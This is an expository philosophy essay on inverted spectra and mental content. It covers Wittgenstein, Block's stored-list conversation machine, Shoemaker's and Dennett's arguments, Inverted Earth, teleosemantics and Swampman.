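Schoettle supports structuralism with a story about a man called Perry, whose days are all alike. Each morning at eight, aliens either attach a device that swaps the colour signals in his optic nerve or remove it. Over the years, colours lose their lasting associations for him, and he refers to them only by phrases such as "the colour of the sky yesterday". Every morning he announces that the colours have switched again. Schoettle argues that someone could engineer Perry so that the same physical description fits him and his surroundings every day.

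If Perry's announcement is true each time, the sky looks different to him on two days when he does and says exactly the same things. Schoettle compares him to a boy whose brother promises every day to give him a dollar tomorrow. The words stay the same, but each day they are about a different day. What Perry's words represent similarly depends on what happened the day before, so his behaviour on a single day does not determine it. Opponents who think experience depends only on the brain's present state will say that the sky looks the same to Perry every day and that he misremembers.

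### Wittgenstein and the colour board

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in *Philosophical Investigations* that, if experience were private, one part of mankind might have one visual impression of red and the rest another, though nobody could verify this. Stern, in *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum*, warns against taking this as Wittgenstein's own opinion, because he was drawing out a consequence of a view he opposed. Stern follows Philippa Foot, who described Wittgenstein's position as the claim that we only think we understand the words we use to state the hypothesis.

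Yet Wittgenstein allowed for a more modest inversion. In notes from the 1930s, he described a man who says one day that he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red, and that glowing coals look cold and the clear sky looks warm. Wittgenstein thought we would be inclined to believe him. He then asked why this should not always be happening if it can happen once, and he worried that the idea of seeing red would then lose its use.

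In 1937 Wittgenstein imagined that everyone carries a board of colour samples from birth. As a child learns the names of colours, he writes each one beside a sample, and nobody else sees which sample he chooses. He consults the board whenever he uses a colour word, and he uses all of them correctly. Wittgenstein thought that if we later found "red" written beside the green sample, we would not have misunderstood the man all along, because where the man points on his board need not have anything to do with what he means by "red".

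This point about the meaning of words is persuasive, and it supports the assumption that Invert means violet by "violet". But the story also contains a real difference between this man and his neighbours, which anyone could find by looking at the board. Block would say that phenomenal character, like the samples, can vary while meaning and content stay the same. The story therefore does not show that inversion is nonsense. Stern thinks that Wittgenstein aimed to make the idea of an inner sample look bizarre rather than to derive a contradiction from it.

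### Beliefs, desires and perfect actors

The best-known argument against the dispositional analysis comes from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Block explains it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. A behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream is being disposed to take one when offered it. But a person who wants an ice cream will not take it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if she would rather not owe anyone a favour. What she does depends on her other beliefs and desires, so we cannot define one mental state by behaviour alone. Similarly, believing that a tomato is red leads someone to pick it only if she wants a red one.

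This objection defeats any analysis that treats mental states one at a time. A behaviourist about content can reply that a subject's dispositions as a whole fix her beliefs and desires as a whole. But different combinations of states might produce the same dispositions, as when we swap red and green in both Invert's beliefs and her desires. The behaviourist needs something like Davidson's principle of charity to exclude the swapped combination.

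Putnam developed this possibility with a community of perfect actors, the "super-super-spartans". They feel pain, but by the laws of their nature they have none of the dispositions that behaviourists associate with it. We can also imagine people who are never in pain but pretend perfectly that they are. If both cases are possible, dispositions to behave are neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

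A behaviourist will ask what makes it true that the spartans are in pain. Putnam's defender can point to their nervous systems, but the behaviourist denies that these alone could make it true. A similar but more realistic objection appeals to paralysis. A paralysed woman may see that a tomato is red without being disposed to do anything about it.

Block suggests that a behaviourist could answer by replacing dispositions with *capacities*. A subject has a capacity if she would respond correctly under suitable internal conditions, such as working muscles and a motive to respond. The paralysed woman therefore has the capacity to sort tomatoes, and an intelligent person who feigns stupidity still has the capacity to talk sensibly. Block also points out that although a person can pretend to be in pain, it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.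 The standard objections therefore leave open whether the capacity to respond sensibly to any input is enough for thought.

### A machine that converses from a stored list

Block designed his stored-list machine in 1981 to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Programmers write down every conversation that two people could type within an hour, then keep those in which at least one party's contributions all make sense. To give the machine a consistent character, they might write its replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the questioner's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

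The machine replies sensibly to everything, but Block holds that it has no mental states. When it types "Tomatoes are red", it believes nothing about tomatoes. If a person would type the same replies, behaviourism about content is false, because the person and the machine behave alike but only the person has thoughts.

Block extends the case beyond conversation. A creature's eyes might work like film cameras, sending its brain pictures made of black and white dots. It could then see only a finite number of sequences of pictures in an hour, and programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each. A robot that used this list would reach, sort and walk as sensibly as we do.

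One objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning that depends on what happens inside. He replies with the case of Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only playing each one's moves against the other. When we find this out, we stop crediting him with the moves, and we do not think we have changed the meaning of "intelligent". Block also allows that intelligent beings may think differently from humans. If Martians wrote for our journals and laughed at our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their brains worked differently. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as looking up responses in a list, do not involve thought.

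Nobody could build the machine. Even for a conversation of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If only one string in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ sensible strings would remain. Block mentions two ways to save space. The machine could store a single reply to each thing the questioner might say, arranged as a branching tree. If the questioner contributes half the words, this leaves 10²⁰⁰ complete conversations. The programmers could also use Basic English, which has 850 words, leaving about 10¹⁴⁶. For a full hour, Block's own rough estimate is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

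A defender of conversational tests can therefore reply that the machine doesn't threaten them in practice, because we can be sure that anything that talks sensibly for an hour isn't using a complete list. Block answers that his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*. Block and Fodor noted in 1972 that philosophers generally hold behaviourism as a thesis about the meaning of mental terms, and a thesis about meaning has to hold in every logically possible case. Block adds that the laws of physics might even permit the machine in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible.

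Block's answer refutes behaviourism about content if we agree with him that the machine has no thoughts. It does not refute the claim that sensible conversation is *evidence* of thought. The person and the machine are equally likely to reply sensibly, but the probability that a complete list exists is practically zero before the conversation and remains so afterwards. Simpler tricks are a more realistic worry. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and it was good at fooling people in short conversations.

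Dennett suggested that behaviourists could add the condition that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the condition concerns what happens inside the system. The condition may also exclude us, because human brains might only postpone such growth long enough to get by.

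None of this counts against the view that Invert and Nonvert represent the same colours. Unlike the machine, Invert does not look up her replies in a list, and her mind may be as rich as Nonvert's. Behaviourism about content could be false even if human beings who behaved alike always represented the same things.

### From one person to two

Shoemaker's reply to verificationism begins with the kind of inversion that Wittgenstein seemed to accept, one within a single person's life. In *Intrasubjective/intersubjective*, Shoemaker (1996) says that the person could verify such an inversion because she would notice that everything looked different, and other people could verify it because they would hear her say so. He thinks it follows that an undetectable difference between two people is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the argument into four stages.

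1. A woman wakes up to find that her colour experiences have been swapped overnight.
2. She learns to call tomatoes "red" again without hesitation, but she remembers that they used to look different.
3. She then loses her memory of how things looked before the change, so that she behaves like anyone else with the same amnesia.
4. If this is possible, someone could have had such experiences since birth, and her behaviour would never have differed from other people's.

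Block gives a version in which the inversion happens at 18 and, by 60, the subject has forgotten everything from before 50.

The argument challenges verificationists because each stage seems to preserve the difference that was present at the stage before. Amnesia removes the woman's evidence of the change, but it is hard to see why it should also change how tomatoes look to her. Other people may still have evidence, such as a surgeon's notes on the operation that swapped the signals in her optic nerves. So there may still be a way to detect the difference even when the woman's present behaviour no longer reveals it.

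A supporter of the Frege–Schlick view will object that the argument assumes what it should prove. Suppose Fred undergoes an inversion and his neighbour does not. The inference that Fred's experience of red must differ from his neighbour's either before or after the inversion holds only if it makes sense to compare the two men's experiences. The supporter accepts that Fred's later experiences differ from his earlier ones but denies that either set is the same as, or different from, his neighbour's.

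This reply is consistent but hard to believe. If Fred and his neighbour are physically alike before the operation, it is natural to say that their experiences are alike too, and that the operation makes them different. To avoid saying this, the supporter has to explain why experiences can be compared at different times within one life but not between two brains that are related in a similar way.

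John Canfield objects on Wittgenstein's behalf that the argument relies on a picture of colours as inner objects that each person has before her mind. According to Canfield, we understand the overnight change because the man in the story describes it, and we wrongly assume that we still understand the story once all such descriptions are removed. Stern makes a similar point by comparing the argument with Descartes's. Our senses sometimes deceive us, but it doesn't follow that they might always do so, since we rely on some perceptions to discover that others are wrong. The warning against inferring "always" from "sometimes" is fair, but Shoemaker's argument moves through a series of particular changes, so a critic should be able to identify the one at which the description stops making sense.

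Shoemaker reports an intentionalist objection that the woman starts to see red things as green and green things as red. On this account, the inversion is still meaningful. If the woman is still misperceiving at the third stage, she represents colours differently from someone who behaves just as she does, and behaviourism about content is false. If her experiences represent colours correctly again without any change in their character, intentionalism is false. Someone who wants to keep both views must say that her experiences changed back as she adapted.

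### Dennett's cases that memory cannot settle

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) gives a reason to doubt that the inversion survives adaptation. His title comes from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names, in which to "quine" something is to deny resolutely that it exists or matters. Dennett accepts that conscious experiences have properties, including those that give them their content, but denies that any of them are indescribable, intrinsic, private and directly known to the subject, as philosophers have supposed qualia to be.

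He first imagines a machine that feeds your visual experience into another person's brain. With eyes closed, that person reports that the sky you are looking at is yellow and the grass is red. A technician then turns the machine's plug upside down in its socket, and the person reports a blue sky and green grass. The engineers could decide which way up the plug should be only by adjusting the machine until the two people's reports agreed, but the original question was whether matching reports show matching experiences.

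Dennett argues that comparing experiences within one life is no easier, because memory is like the cable. Suppose you wake up and the grass looks red. A surgeon could have caused this in two ways.

- He swapped the signals in your optic nerves, so that your experiences are inverted.
- He left those signals alone and changed the links by which you compare today's colours with your memories, so that only your reactions are inverted.

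Both operations would lead you to exclaim that the grass had turned red. You could not find out which had happened by attending to your experience.

Dennett's most realistic example concerds two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who both used to love their company's coffee and no longer do. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as it did six years ago, but he has become more sophisticated. Sanborn says his standards are unchanged, but the coffee now tastes different to him. Either may be wrong. Chase's experience may have shifted too slowly for him to notice, and Sanborn may remember the old taste as better than it was, just as people remember a childhood classroom as bigger than it was.

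Tests could help. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee he tasted a few minutes earlier, we should not trust his comparison with six years ago. Finding a fault close to Sanborn's taste buds would support his story. But Dennett thinks such tests can distinguish only the extreme cases. A person's behaviour results from both how the coffee tastes and how he reacts to the taste, and a small change in one can look just like a small change in the other.

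He then imagines that a surgeon crosses Chase's taste nerves, so that sugar tastes salty to him. Chase gradually adapts until he passes every test and says that sugar tastes sweet. Physiologists discover that he adapted through a change in the process that compares tastes with memories. On one account, sugar still tastes salty to him, but he has adjusted his memories to match. On the other, the comparison happens before the experience, and sugar tastes sweet to him again. Dennett claims that neither Chase nor the physiologists could tell which account is right.

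These cases are good evidence that people can be wrong about whether their own experience has changed. They also weaken the second and third stages of Shoemaker's argument, since the woman's memory of different colours does not prove that her experience is still inverted. But Shoemaker needs only the possibility that it is, and Dennett's description of the two operations seems to allow that. We would have to assume that any fact about how sugar tastes to Chase must be discoverable to conclude that there is no such fact. A verificationist who used Dennett's cases to answer Shoemaker would therefore be assuming verificationism in order to defend it.

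A better theory of the brain might also favour one of the two accounts of Chase. Scientists might find that, in many people and for many senses, reports of experience depend on activity at one stage of processing. If that stage came before the comparison with memory, they would have a reason to say that sugar still tasted salty to Chase. Dennett thinks physiologists might choose one account in this way, but that they would then be using "qualia" for something other than what Chase had in mind.

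### A more permissive verificationism

Few philosophers now call themselves verificationists. Critics have objected that hardly any statement can be proved conclusively, and that verificationism is meaningless by its own standard, since no observation could test it. *Verificationism Revisited* defends a version that escapes both objections, in which a statement is meaningful if and only if it is logically possible to have some evidence for or against it. Schlick had already said in 1936 that testing need only be possible in principle, so statements about distant galaxies can be meaningful. The newer version also counts simplicity and explanatory power as evidence. Verificationism itself is then meaningful, because philosophers can weigh arguments for and against it.

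This version is plausible, but it no longer rules out hidden inversions. *Verificationism Revisited* holds that the claim that nobody has an inverted spectrum is reasonably well confirmed, because it is simpler than the alternative. We can accept that the universe did not shrink overnight for the same reason. If we can have evidence that nobody has an inverted spectrum, the claim that somebody does must also be meaningful, though it is probably false.

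A verificationist who wants to infer identical content from identical behaviour therefore faces a choice. If only behaviour counts as evidence, a difference in content that behaviour can't reveal is meaningless, but we have no good reason to accept such a narrow rule. If any relevant evidence counts, the rule is easy to accept, but two people who behave alike may still differ in content.

### Behaviour as part of the best explanation

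A more moderate position is that behaviour is evidence for the hypothesis that best explains it. Scientists reason this way when they accept a theory because it explains their observations more simply than its rivals. If a stranger finds her coat on a crowded rack, answers questions about it and notices that a button is missing, the best explanation is that she sees the coat and has beliefs about it. Alternatives include an extraordinary run of luck, which would make her behaviour very improbable, and a stored list of responses, which would predict it perfectly but has tiny prior odds.

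The same method works less well for Invert, since we have only the prior odds to judge whether the stranger sees colours as Invert does or as Nonvert does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a sceptical argument based on this point. According to the argument, other people's behaviour does not favour the view that tomatoes give them the same experience as you. You have no other evidence for this view, so you do not know that it is true. Block accepts that we do not know whether anyone is inverted. Others reply that we have further evidence, because other people are biologically like us.

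That reply may seem to rest on a single case, since you have direct experience of only your own mind. One case can be enough if we have reason to expect uniformity. A chemist who has melted one pure sample of copper can predict the melting point of the next, but a doctor who has tested one patient's blood group has learned very little about the next patient's. To argue from similarity of make-up, we have to decide whether colour experience is more like a melting point or a blood group.

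Human beings inherit similar eyes and brains, which develop in similar ways, so large differences in experience between people are unlikely. The variation in unique green suggests that small ones are common. The argument also assumes that similar brains produce similar experiences. Someone who rejects that assumption would need to explain why experience varies from person to person when everything we know to affect it stays the same.

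The simple colour space with four hues on a circle allows us to see how the argument weakens. Suppose that we meet a subject whose similarity judgements show that her experiences have this structure, and suppose that they come from the same range as ours. There are then eight ways of assigning experiences to the hues that fit everything she does. Let *s* be the probability that her make-up is enough like ours to give her our assignment. If it isn't, suppose that all eight are equally likely. The probability that she has the same experiences as we do is then

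*s* + (1 − *s*) / 8.

| *s* | Probability that her experiences match ours | Odds in favour of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | about 113 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 91% | about 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 56% | about 1.3 to 1 |
| 0 | 12.5% | 1 to 7 |

The values of *s* are invented, but more similarity judgements would not change the last two columns, because all eight assignments predict the same judgements. If the subject might also have experiences outside the human range, the probability of a match is even lower. An intentionalist will say the same about content.

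We usually cannot give *s* an exact value, because we do not know which similarities matter. A sister resembles us in almost every way that could be relevant. An octopus has nerve cells, as we do, but a very different brain. Block's Martians behave like us but work differently inside, so we might be confident that they think and still have little idea what red things look like to them. If experience depends on how a system processes information, a silicon machine could resemble us in the respect that matters. If experience depends on living tissue, even a silicon machine that copied the organisation of our brains would not.

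Beliefs about public things depend less on this assumption. If a Martian says that there is a tomato behind the sofa, goes to fetch it and is surprised to find a ball, we have good reason to think that he believed what he said. A rival account would have to explain his words, his route and his surprise separately. We need not assume that the tomato looks to him as it looks to us, but we must assume that his own processing, and not someone else's, produces his behaviour.

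## Causes and history as evidence beyond behaviour

Besides watching what a subject does, we can often find out what causes her inner states, and sometimes how she or her ancestors came to have them. Speaks describes two arguments that use facts about causes to defend Invert's accuracy.

The first argument applies a covariation theory to colour, as Chalmers does to space. Since birth, the violet of plums has caused one kind of experience in Invert and the corresponding kind in Nonvert. If a state represents whatever normally causes it, both women's experiences represent violet. Speaks points out that the argument needs only part of this theory.

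1. Invert's experience of a plum represents some colour.
2. An experience represents a colour only if that colour normally causes experiences of the same kind in the same subject.
3. Violet is the only colour that normally causes the kind of experience Invert has of the plum.
4. So her experience represents violet.

The second argument appeals to *wide functional role*, a state's typical causes and effects inside and outside the body. When Invert sees a plum, the plum's violet colour causes a state that leads her to say "violet" and to group the plum with aubergines. Nonvert's corresponding state has the same causes and effects. If wide functional role determines content, the two states have the same content.

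Speaks finds this premise more plausible than the covariation theory. It makes a weaker claim, because it applies only to states that match in their effects as well as their causes. But people whose colour experiences are merely shifted make different judgements about some shades, so their states differ in functional role. The first argument still works for these shifts, while the second works only if a complete inversion could leave every cause and effect unchanged. The asymmetries of human colour space make that doubtful for us.

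Heine, in *Against Character Constraints*, goes much further than either argument. She holds that for any visible objects and any visual character, some possible creature could see those objects correctly through an experience with that character. She imagines two simple species looking at a black triangular block. The Normals see it as we would. The Weirds see only a uniform grey, which darkens as the block gets wider and fades as it gets narrower. Both species keep track of the block's width. Heine argues that anyone who sees a thing correctly must track some aspect of it, but that we have no justification for further restricting what the experience is like. A critic can agree that a Weird could learn the block's width from the grey, but doubt that the grey presents anything triangular.

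### Error and normal conditions

If a state represented everything that caused it, it could never be wrong. A real ice cream can make someone believe that there is an ice cream in front of her, but so can a plastic one or a hologram. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau points out that on a simple causal theory, her belief would be about either a real ice cream or anything that might fool her. Similarly, someone who sees a green, unripe tomato as red under a red lamp would not be misperceiving it, because her experience would represent red things or green things under red lamps.

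Covariation theorists therefore count only the causes that operate in certain conditions. Macpherson (2005), in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, quotes the definition given by Michael Tye, a leading intentionalist. In slightly simplified form, a state *S* represents that *P* if and only if,

in optimal conditions, the subject would be in *S* if and only if *P*, and because *P*.

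Red light is presumably not optimal for seeing colours, so by the definition, we can say that the unripe tomato looks red and that this is an error.

Optimal conditions are hard to define. If they are the usual ones, the nervous mouse, which runs from a hundred harmless things for every cat, has no false alarms, because harmless things are what usually cause its alarm. If they are the conditions in which the subject perceives correctly, the definition is circular, since it was supposed to explain correct perception. We might instead require good light and eyes that work as they should, but then we need to know how eyes should work. Many philosophers look for the answer in the history of the species.

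If Invert and Nonvert can represent the same colour through different kinds of experience, something other than an experience's character must determine which colour it represents. In *An argument for the impossibility of spectrum inversion without difference in representation*, Speaks (2009) argues that, whatever this is, it must pair characters with colours one to one within a single subject. Otherwise a wall could keep looking the same yellow to a man while his experience flickered between the characters we associate with red, green and blue, which Speaks finds plainly impossible.

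He then imagines a creature in which green things cause a green-type experience on some occasions and a red-type experience on others. On Tye's definition, an experience represents green only if it occurs when, and only when, something green is there. Neither type meets this condition, so neither represents green, or any other colour. The creature would have vivid colour experiences in which nothing seemed to have a colour. If yellow-type and orange-type experiences worked normally, a screen could look yellow to it, then orange, and then stop looking coloured at all as the experience became red-type. If we relaxed the definition to require only that nothing but green causes the experience, both types would represent green, and the creature's experience could switch between them while the colour it represented stayed the same.

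A covariation theorist might answer that such an erratic creature could represent a surface as coloured without representing which colour it has. But a theorist who says this abandons the definition, because no single colour property covaries with each type of experience. Speaks thinks his argument favours intentionalism, but also that it counts equally against intentionalists who explain content by causes. His argument therefore does not support using Tye's definition to show that Invert misperceives.

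### Block's journey to Inverted Earth

In the inverted-spectrum case, two people's colour experiences differ in character but have the same causes. In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) describes a case in which one person's experiences keep their character while their causes change. He thinks this case makes a better argument than the inverted spectrum.

1. On Inverted Earth, everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are also swapped, so they call their yellow sky "blue".
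2. Scientists drug a woman on Earth, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and change the pigments in her skin. They take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces a counterpart who has led the same kind of life.
3. When she wakes up, the lenses cancel out the strange colours. The sky looks as it always did, and when she remarks that it is blue, her new neighbours agree.
4. At first she is wrong, because she still means blue by "blue". But as the years pass, she comes to use colour words as her neighbours do, and yellow things become the normal cause of the experiences she has when she looks up. The contents of her thoughts and experiences shift accordingly.

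The last step relies on *externalism* about content, the view that what a person's states represent depends partly on her surroundings. Putnam argued for externalism about thought by imagining a planet where the clear liquid in lakes and taps is some substance other than H₂O. The inhabitants' word "water" refers to that substance, even though they cannot tell it apart from H₂O.

If the contents of her experiences do shift while their character stays the same, they change as follows.

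| What she sees | Its colour | What the experience is like | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky on Earth | blue | as the sky always looked | blue |
| A lemon on Earth | yellow | as lemons always looked | yellow |
| The sky in her first week on Inverted Earth | yellow | as the sky always looked | blue |
| The sky forty years later | yellow | as the sky always looked | yellow |

The experiences in the first and last rows have the same character but different contents, which intentionalism allows. The second and last rows refute intentionalism, because both experiences represent yellow but differ in character.

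This argument does not require human colour space to be symmetrical. The woman's brain receives the same signals before and after the journey, so her experiences keep whatever structure they had. Someone who recorded only her movements and the sounds she made would find no change. He would have to look at the sky and listen to her neighbours to discover that her word "blue" had come to mean yellow.

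### Whether the traveller's experiences change

An intentionalist has to say that the contents and character of the woman's experiences either both change or both stay the same. In *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, Bain (2007) sorts accounts of such cases into "Yes" and "No" views, according to whether they hold that the contents change.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who invented Inverted Earth in 1982, gave the first answer. In his version, the sky eventually looks orange to a person who has adapted to the lenses. A defender can explain why she doesn't notice the change by saying that the contents of her memories have shifted too, so that she misremembers the sky on Earth as orange.

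Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, objects that this explains why she would miss a change but gives no reason to think one occurs. Harman's view implies that what it is like to see the sky can reverse without any relevant change in her body. Putnam's story about water persuades many people that thoughts depend on surroundings, but very few find it plausible that the look of the sky does too. An argument from externalism about the character of memories also assumes much of what the covariation theorist needs to prove.

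The change would also be hard to describe. Macpherson imagines a woman who often flies between the two planets and wears the lenses only on Inverted Earth. During a short flight in a grey cabin, she keeps picturing the sky she has just left. If the character of her memory depends on where she is, then at some point the sky she is picturing must suddenly change colour without her noticing. If the change is slow instead, Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, asks what the experience would be like halfway between blue and yellow. It cannot pass through the other hues, because it would then have, for example, the character of seeing green without representing green. This problem led Tye to abandon the first answer.

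Tye later answered that the woman's experience of the sky still represents blue, so she misperceives the sky for as long as she stays. On his view, lenses that invert colours prevent conditions from being optimal, and without them she would have that experience when looking at blue things. Fred Dretske reached the same conclusion from evolution. He held that an experience represents what that kind of experience evolved to carry information about. The woman's experience of the sky is of a kind that evolved to carry information about blue, and time on another planet cannot change that. In the 1990s Tye also appealed to evolutionary history for creatures that have one.

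### Macpherson's objection to the second answer

Macpherson argues that the second answer conflicts with the usual externalist view of thought, which Tye and Dretske accept. After forty years on Inverted Earth, the woman says, "The sky looks blue to me." According to externalists about thought, she now means yellow by "blue", so she believes the sky looks yellow to her. But on the second answer, the sky still looks blue to her. She is therefore wrong about how the sky looks to her, though right about its colour, and the same is true of everything she sees. Macpherson thinks we should reject any view on which an attentive person could be so badly mistaken about her present experience.

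A defender might say that "the sky looks blue" is only an indirect report, perhaps meaning that the woman's experience is of the sort that things she calls "blue" typically cause, which is true. To test this, Macpherson describes a room where everything keeps changing colour while a series of lenses cancels out the changes. A person inside can tell us by radio that a tomato still looks red to him, and he seems to be right. But if he means that his experience is of the sort that red things typically cause, he becomes wrong after he has been there long enough.

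Saying that people's colour words keep the meanings they had when first learned does not help either. If the scientists had taken the woman as a baby, she would have learned to speak on Inverted Earth, and the mistake about her experience would return.

Macpherson concludes that an intentionalist who is an externalist about experience has one good option, which is to say that the content of a colour belief comes from the content of the experiences that lead to it. The woman then goes on believing, wrongly, that the sky is blue and, rightly, that it looks blue. Macpherson thinks this option requires giving up Putnam's and Burge's reasons for externalism about thought, and that anyone who accepts those reasons should reject intentionalism.

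Speaks thinks the drawback is smaller. Externalists argued that some thoughts depend on a person's surroundings and community, not that all of them do in the same way. They could treat "water" as Putnam did and make an exception for "blue". This seems logically right, but the exception means that a woman who has agreed with her neighbours about colours for forty years has false beliefs about nearly every colour, a result Tye and Dretske wanted to avoid.

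### Teleosemantics

*Teleosemantics* turns the appeal to history into a general theory of content. We say that hearts are for pumping blood because our ancestors' hearts pumped it and we have hearts as a result. On Papineau's general account, a thing's purpose is to do *B* if it is there now because a selection process favoured things that did *B*. The process can be natural selection or learning within one lifetime.

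Papineau applies this account to beliefs and desires. A desire is a desire for whatever result selection favoured it for producing. The purpose of beliefs is to guide actions so that they satisfy desires, and a belief's truth condition is the condition in which the actions it guides do satisfy them. Success semantics thus becomes part of a theory that also explains what would satisfy a desire. Ruth Millikan, who published a similar theory in 1984, also focuses on whatever uses a representation, and asks what conditions had to hold for those users to do what selection favoured them for doing.

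This account allows for error without relying on usual causes. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves. Jerry Fodor objected that its inner state might represent small dark things instead of flies. Papineau replies that a state's purpose depends on its effects. The state makes the frog snap, and snapping benefited its ancestors when the dark thing was a fly. So the state represents a fly, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet is mistaken.

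Papineau thinks history can also settle questions that behaviour leaves open. He imagines a woman who often wants to go to a certain place in a park but doesn't know why. She may want to see the flowers or enjoy the quiet, and nothing she does or says favours either explanation. But one of these results may be why the desire has persisted, and on his theory that result is what she wants.

Under teleosemantics, the experiences of people who behave alike can therefore represent different things. If a fault before birth crossed the nerves behind Invert's eyes, a plum causes in her the kind of experience that selection favoured in her ancestors for its connection with yellow. On Dretske's view, she wrongly sees the plum as yellow. If her ancestors had all been inverted for thousands of generations, selection would have favoured that kind of experience for its connection with violet, and she would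 correctly see the plum as violet. If content depends on history, the parity argument fails whenever the two women's histories differ in this way.

Whether Invert sees the plum correctly in the first case depends on how we classify her states. Dretske classifies them by the kinds of experience that evolved. But Invert has also learned to use the experience plums give her to find violet things, and learning is a form of selection too. If we classify the state by what it does in her, she may be seeing the plum correctly. The history alone does not show which classification to use.

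### Swampman

The best-known objection to such theories uses a case Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the molecules there form an exact physical duplicate of a living man. This Swampman walks to the man's house, greets his friends and would go on behaving like the man for years. Davidson held that Swampman would have no thoughts, but many philosophers find this hard to believe and count it against any theory that implies it.

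No process of selection has produced any of Swampman's states, so on teleosemantics they have no purposes and represent nothing. Lalor (1998) sets out the reasoning in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*. A state has content only if there is a standard by which it can be right or wrong, and history provides that standard. Suppose the duplicate forms while the original man is having a heart attack. The man's heart is failing because hearts are supposed to pump blood. The duplicate's organ pumps just as badly, but it isn't failing, because it isn't supposed to do anything. According to teleosemanticists, his visual system isn't supposed to do anything either, so it can't represent things rightly or wrongly.

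If intentionalism is also true, Swampman has no experiences either. Dretske accepted this conclusion, but Macpherson reports that most philosophers find it absurd. She reports that many also think it would prevent us from knowing that we have experiences ourselves, since Swampman would be just as sure that he had them. She does not find this second objection convincing.

Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a scientific reduction, like the theory that water is H₂O, not an analysis of what we ordinarily mean by "belief". Such reductions sometimes correct our judgements. For example, if a liquid is matter whose molecules hold together without long-range order, then glass is a liquid. We may likewise have to accept that Swampman has no beliefs.

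This reply is fair, but the correction is large. When Swampman opens the fridge, the state that makes him do it works just as the original man's belief that there is milk inside would. To deny that this state is a belief, we have to say that its history matters more to what it is than everything it now does. Papineau brings in history to explain why people whose brains realise the desire for ice cream in physically different ways all end up with ice cream. He thinks this would be an incredible coincidence if selection had not favoured those brain states for that result. But this supports a claim about how such states usually arise, and Swampman is by definition an exception.

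Lalor proposes a middle position. When a fly buzzes around Swampman and he tracks it with his eyes and waves it away, his states come to be about the fly, because only contact with it sustains them. If someone moved him between planets with different insects before he could complete a single act of perception, his states would not be about any of the insects. On this view, Swampman can acquire beliefs, but he has none in the first instant, even though his dispositions are already those of a normal man.

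Swampman is also a problem for the evolutionary reply to Inverted Earth. Tye suggested that evolution fixes content for creatures that have evolved, while present causes fix it for a creature like Swampman. Speaks reports Block's answer that Swampman could also travel to Inverted Earth, where the contents of his experiences would shift because he has no evolutionary history to fix them. Tye's appeal to optimal conditions was meant to cover this case too, by counting the lenses as an interference for both the evolved man and his duplicate. Speaks asks what Tye would say about a duplicate who forms on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in place, since nothing in his past makes seeing without lenses the normal condition for him.

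If Swampman has no thoughts, behaviour does not determine mental content. But he is, like Block's machine, too improbable to weaken behaviour as evidence. Lalor compares the case to the saying that whatever walks and quacks like a duck is a duck, which is good advice because almost nothing else walks and quacks like one.

### Why teleosemantics conflicts with verificationism

On Papineau's theory, a belief's truth condition depends on the belief's effects, specifically on when the actions it leads to satisfy desires. Those circumstances may be quite different from the ones that cause people to form the belief. Papineau openly presents this conclusion as anti-verificationist, because some verificationists tied the meaning of a judgement to the circumstances in which people make it.

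The difference may come from a change of surroundings. People judge sizes badly underwater, for example, because they rely on habits developed on land. Selection may also favour false beliefs, as Stich argued. Papineau suggests that it may have inclined people to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they will not be hurt, so that they don't flinch. One might object that the belief's purpose is then to occur even when people will be hurt, so teleosemantics should count it as true in those cases. Papineau answers that this is a special purpose, and that the normal purpose of a belief is to help satisfy desires. A coward who goes into battle because he believes he is safe, and who wants above all to stay unharmed, gets what he wants only if the belief is true.

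Verificationists may reply that meaning depends on when people *ought* to make a judgement, not on when they do. But verificationists usually appeal to the community's practice to say when people ought to make it. Papineau argues that this practice can't provide the standard if nearly everyone can be wrong nearly all the time.

A whole community could therefore misperceive without any sign of it in what its members do, say or find obvious. Content would still be discoverable, because biologists can study how a trait evolved. Papineau's theory is compatible with the more permissive verificationism, which counts any relevant evidence, but it conflicts with the narrower idea that the evidence speakers themselves go by must determine what they mean.

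### When causes and behaviour conflict

Violet things cause Invert's experience of a plum, and the experience leads her to do what suits violet things, so its causes and her behaviour support the same answer about what it represents. In *Mental Content* (1989), Colin McGinn described a case in which they support different answers. Things of one shape normally cause a subject's experience, but the experience leads to behaviour that fits a different shape.

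Suppose round plates normally cause a certain experience in a man. Whenever he has it, he moves his finger along four straight lines with sharp turns between them, and he tries to fit the plate into a square hole. A covariation theory implies that he correctly sees the plate as round and that something goes wrong between perceiving and acting. McGinn went by the man's behaviour and held that he sees the plate as square, even though no square thing normally causes the experience.

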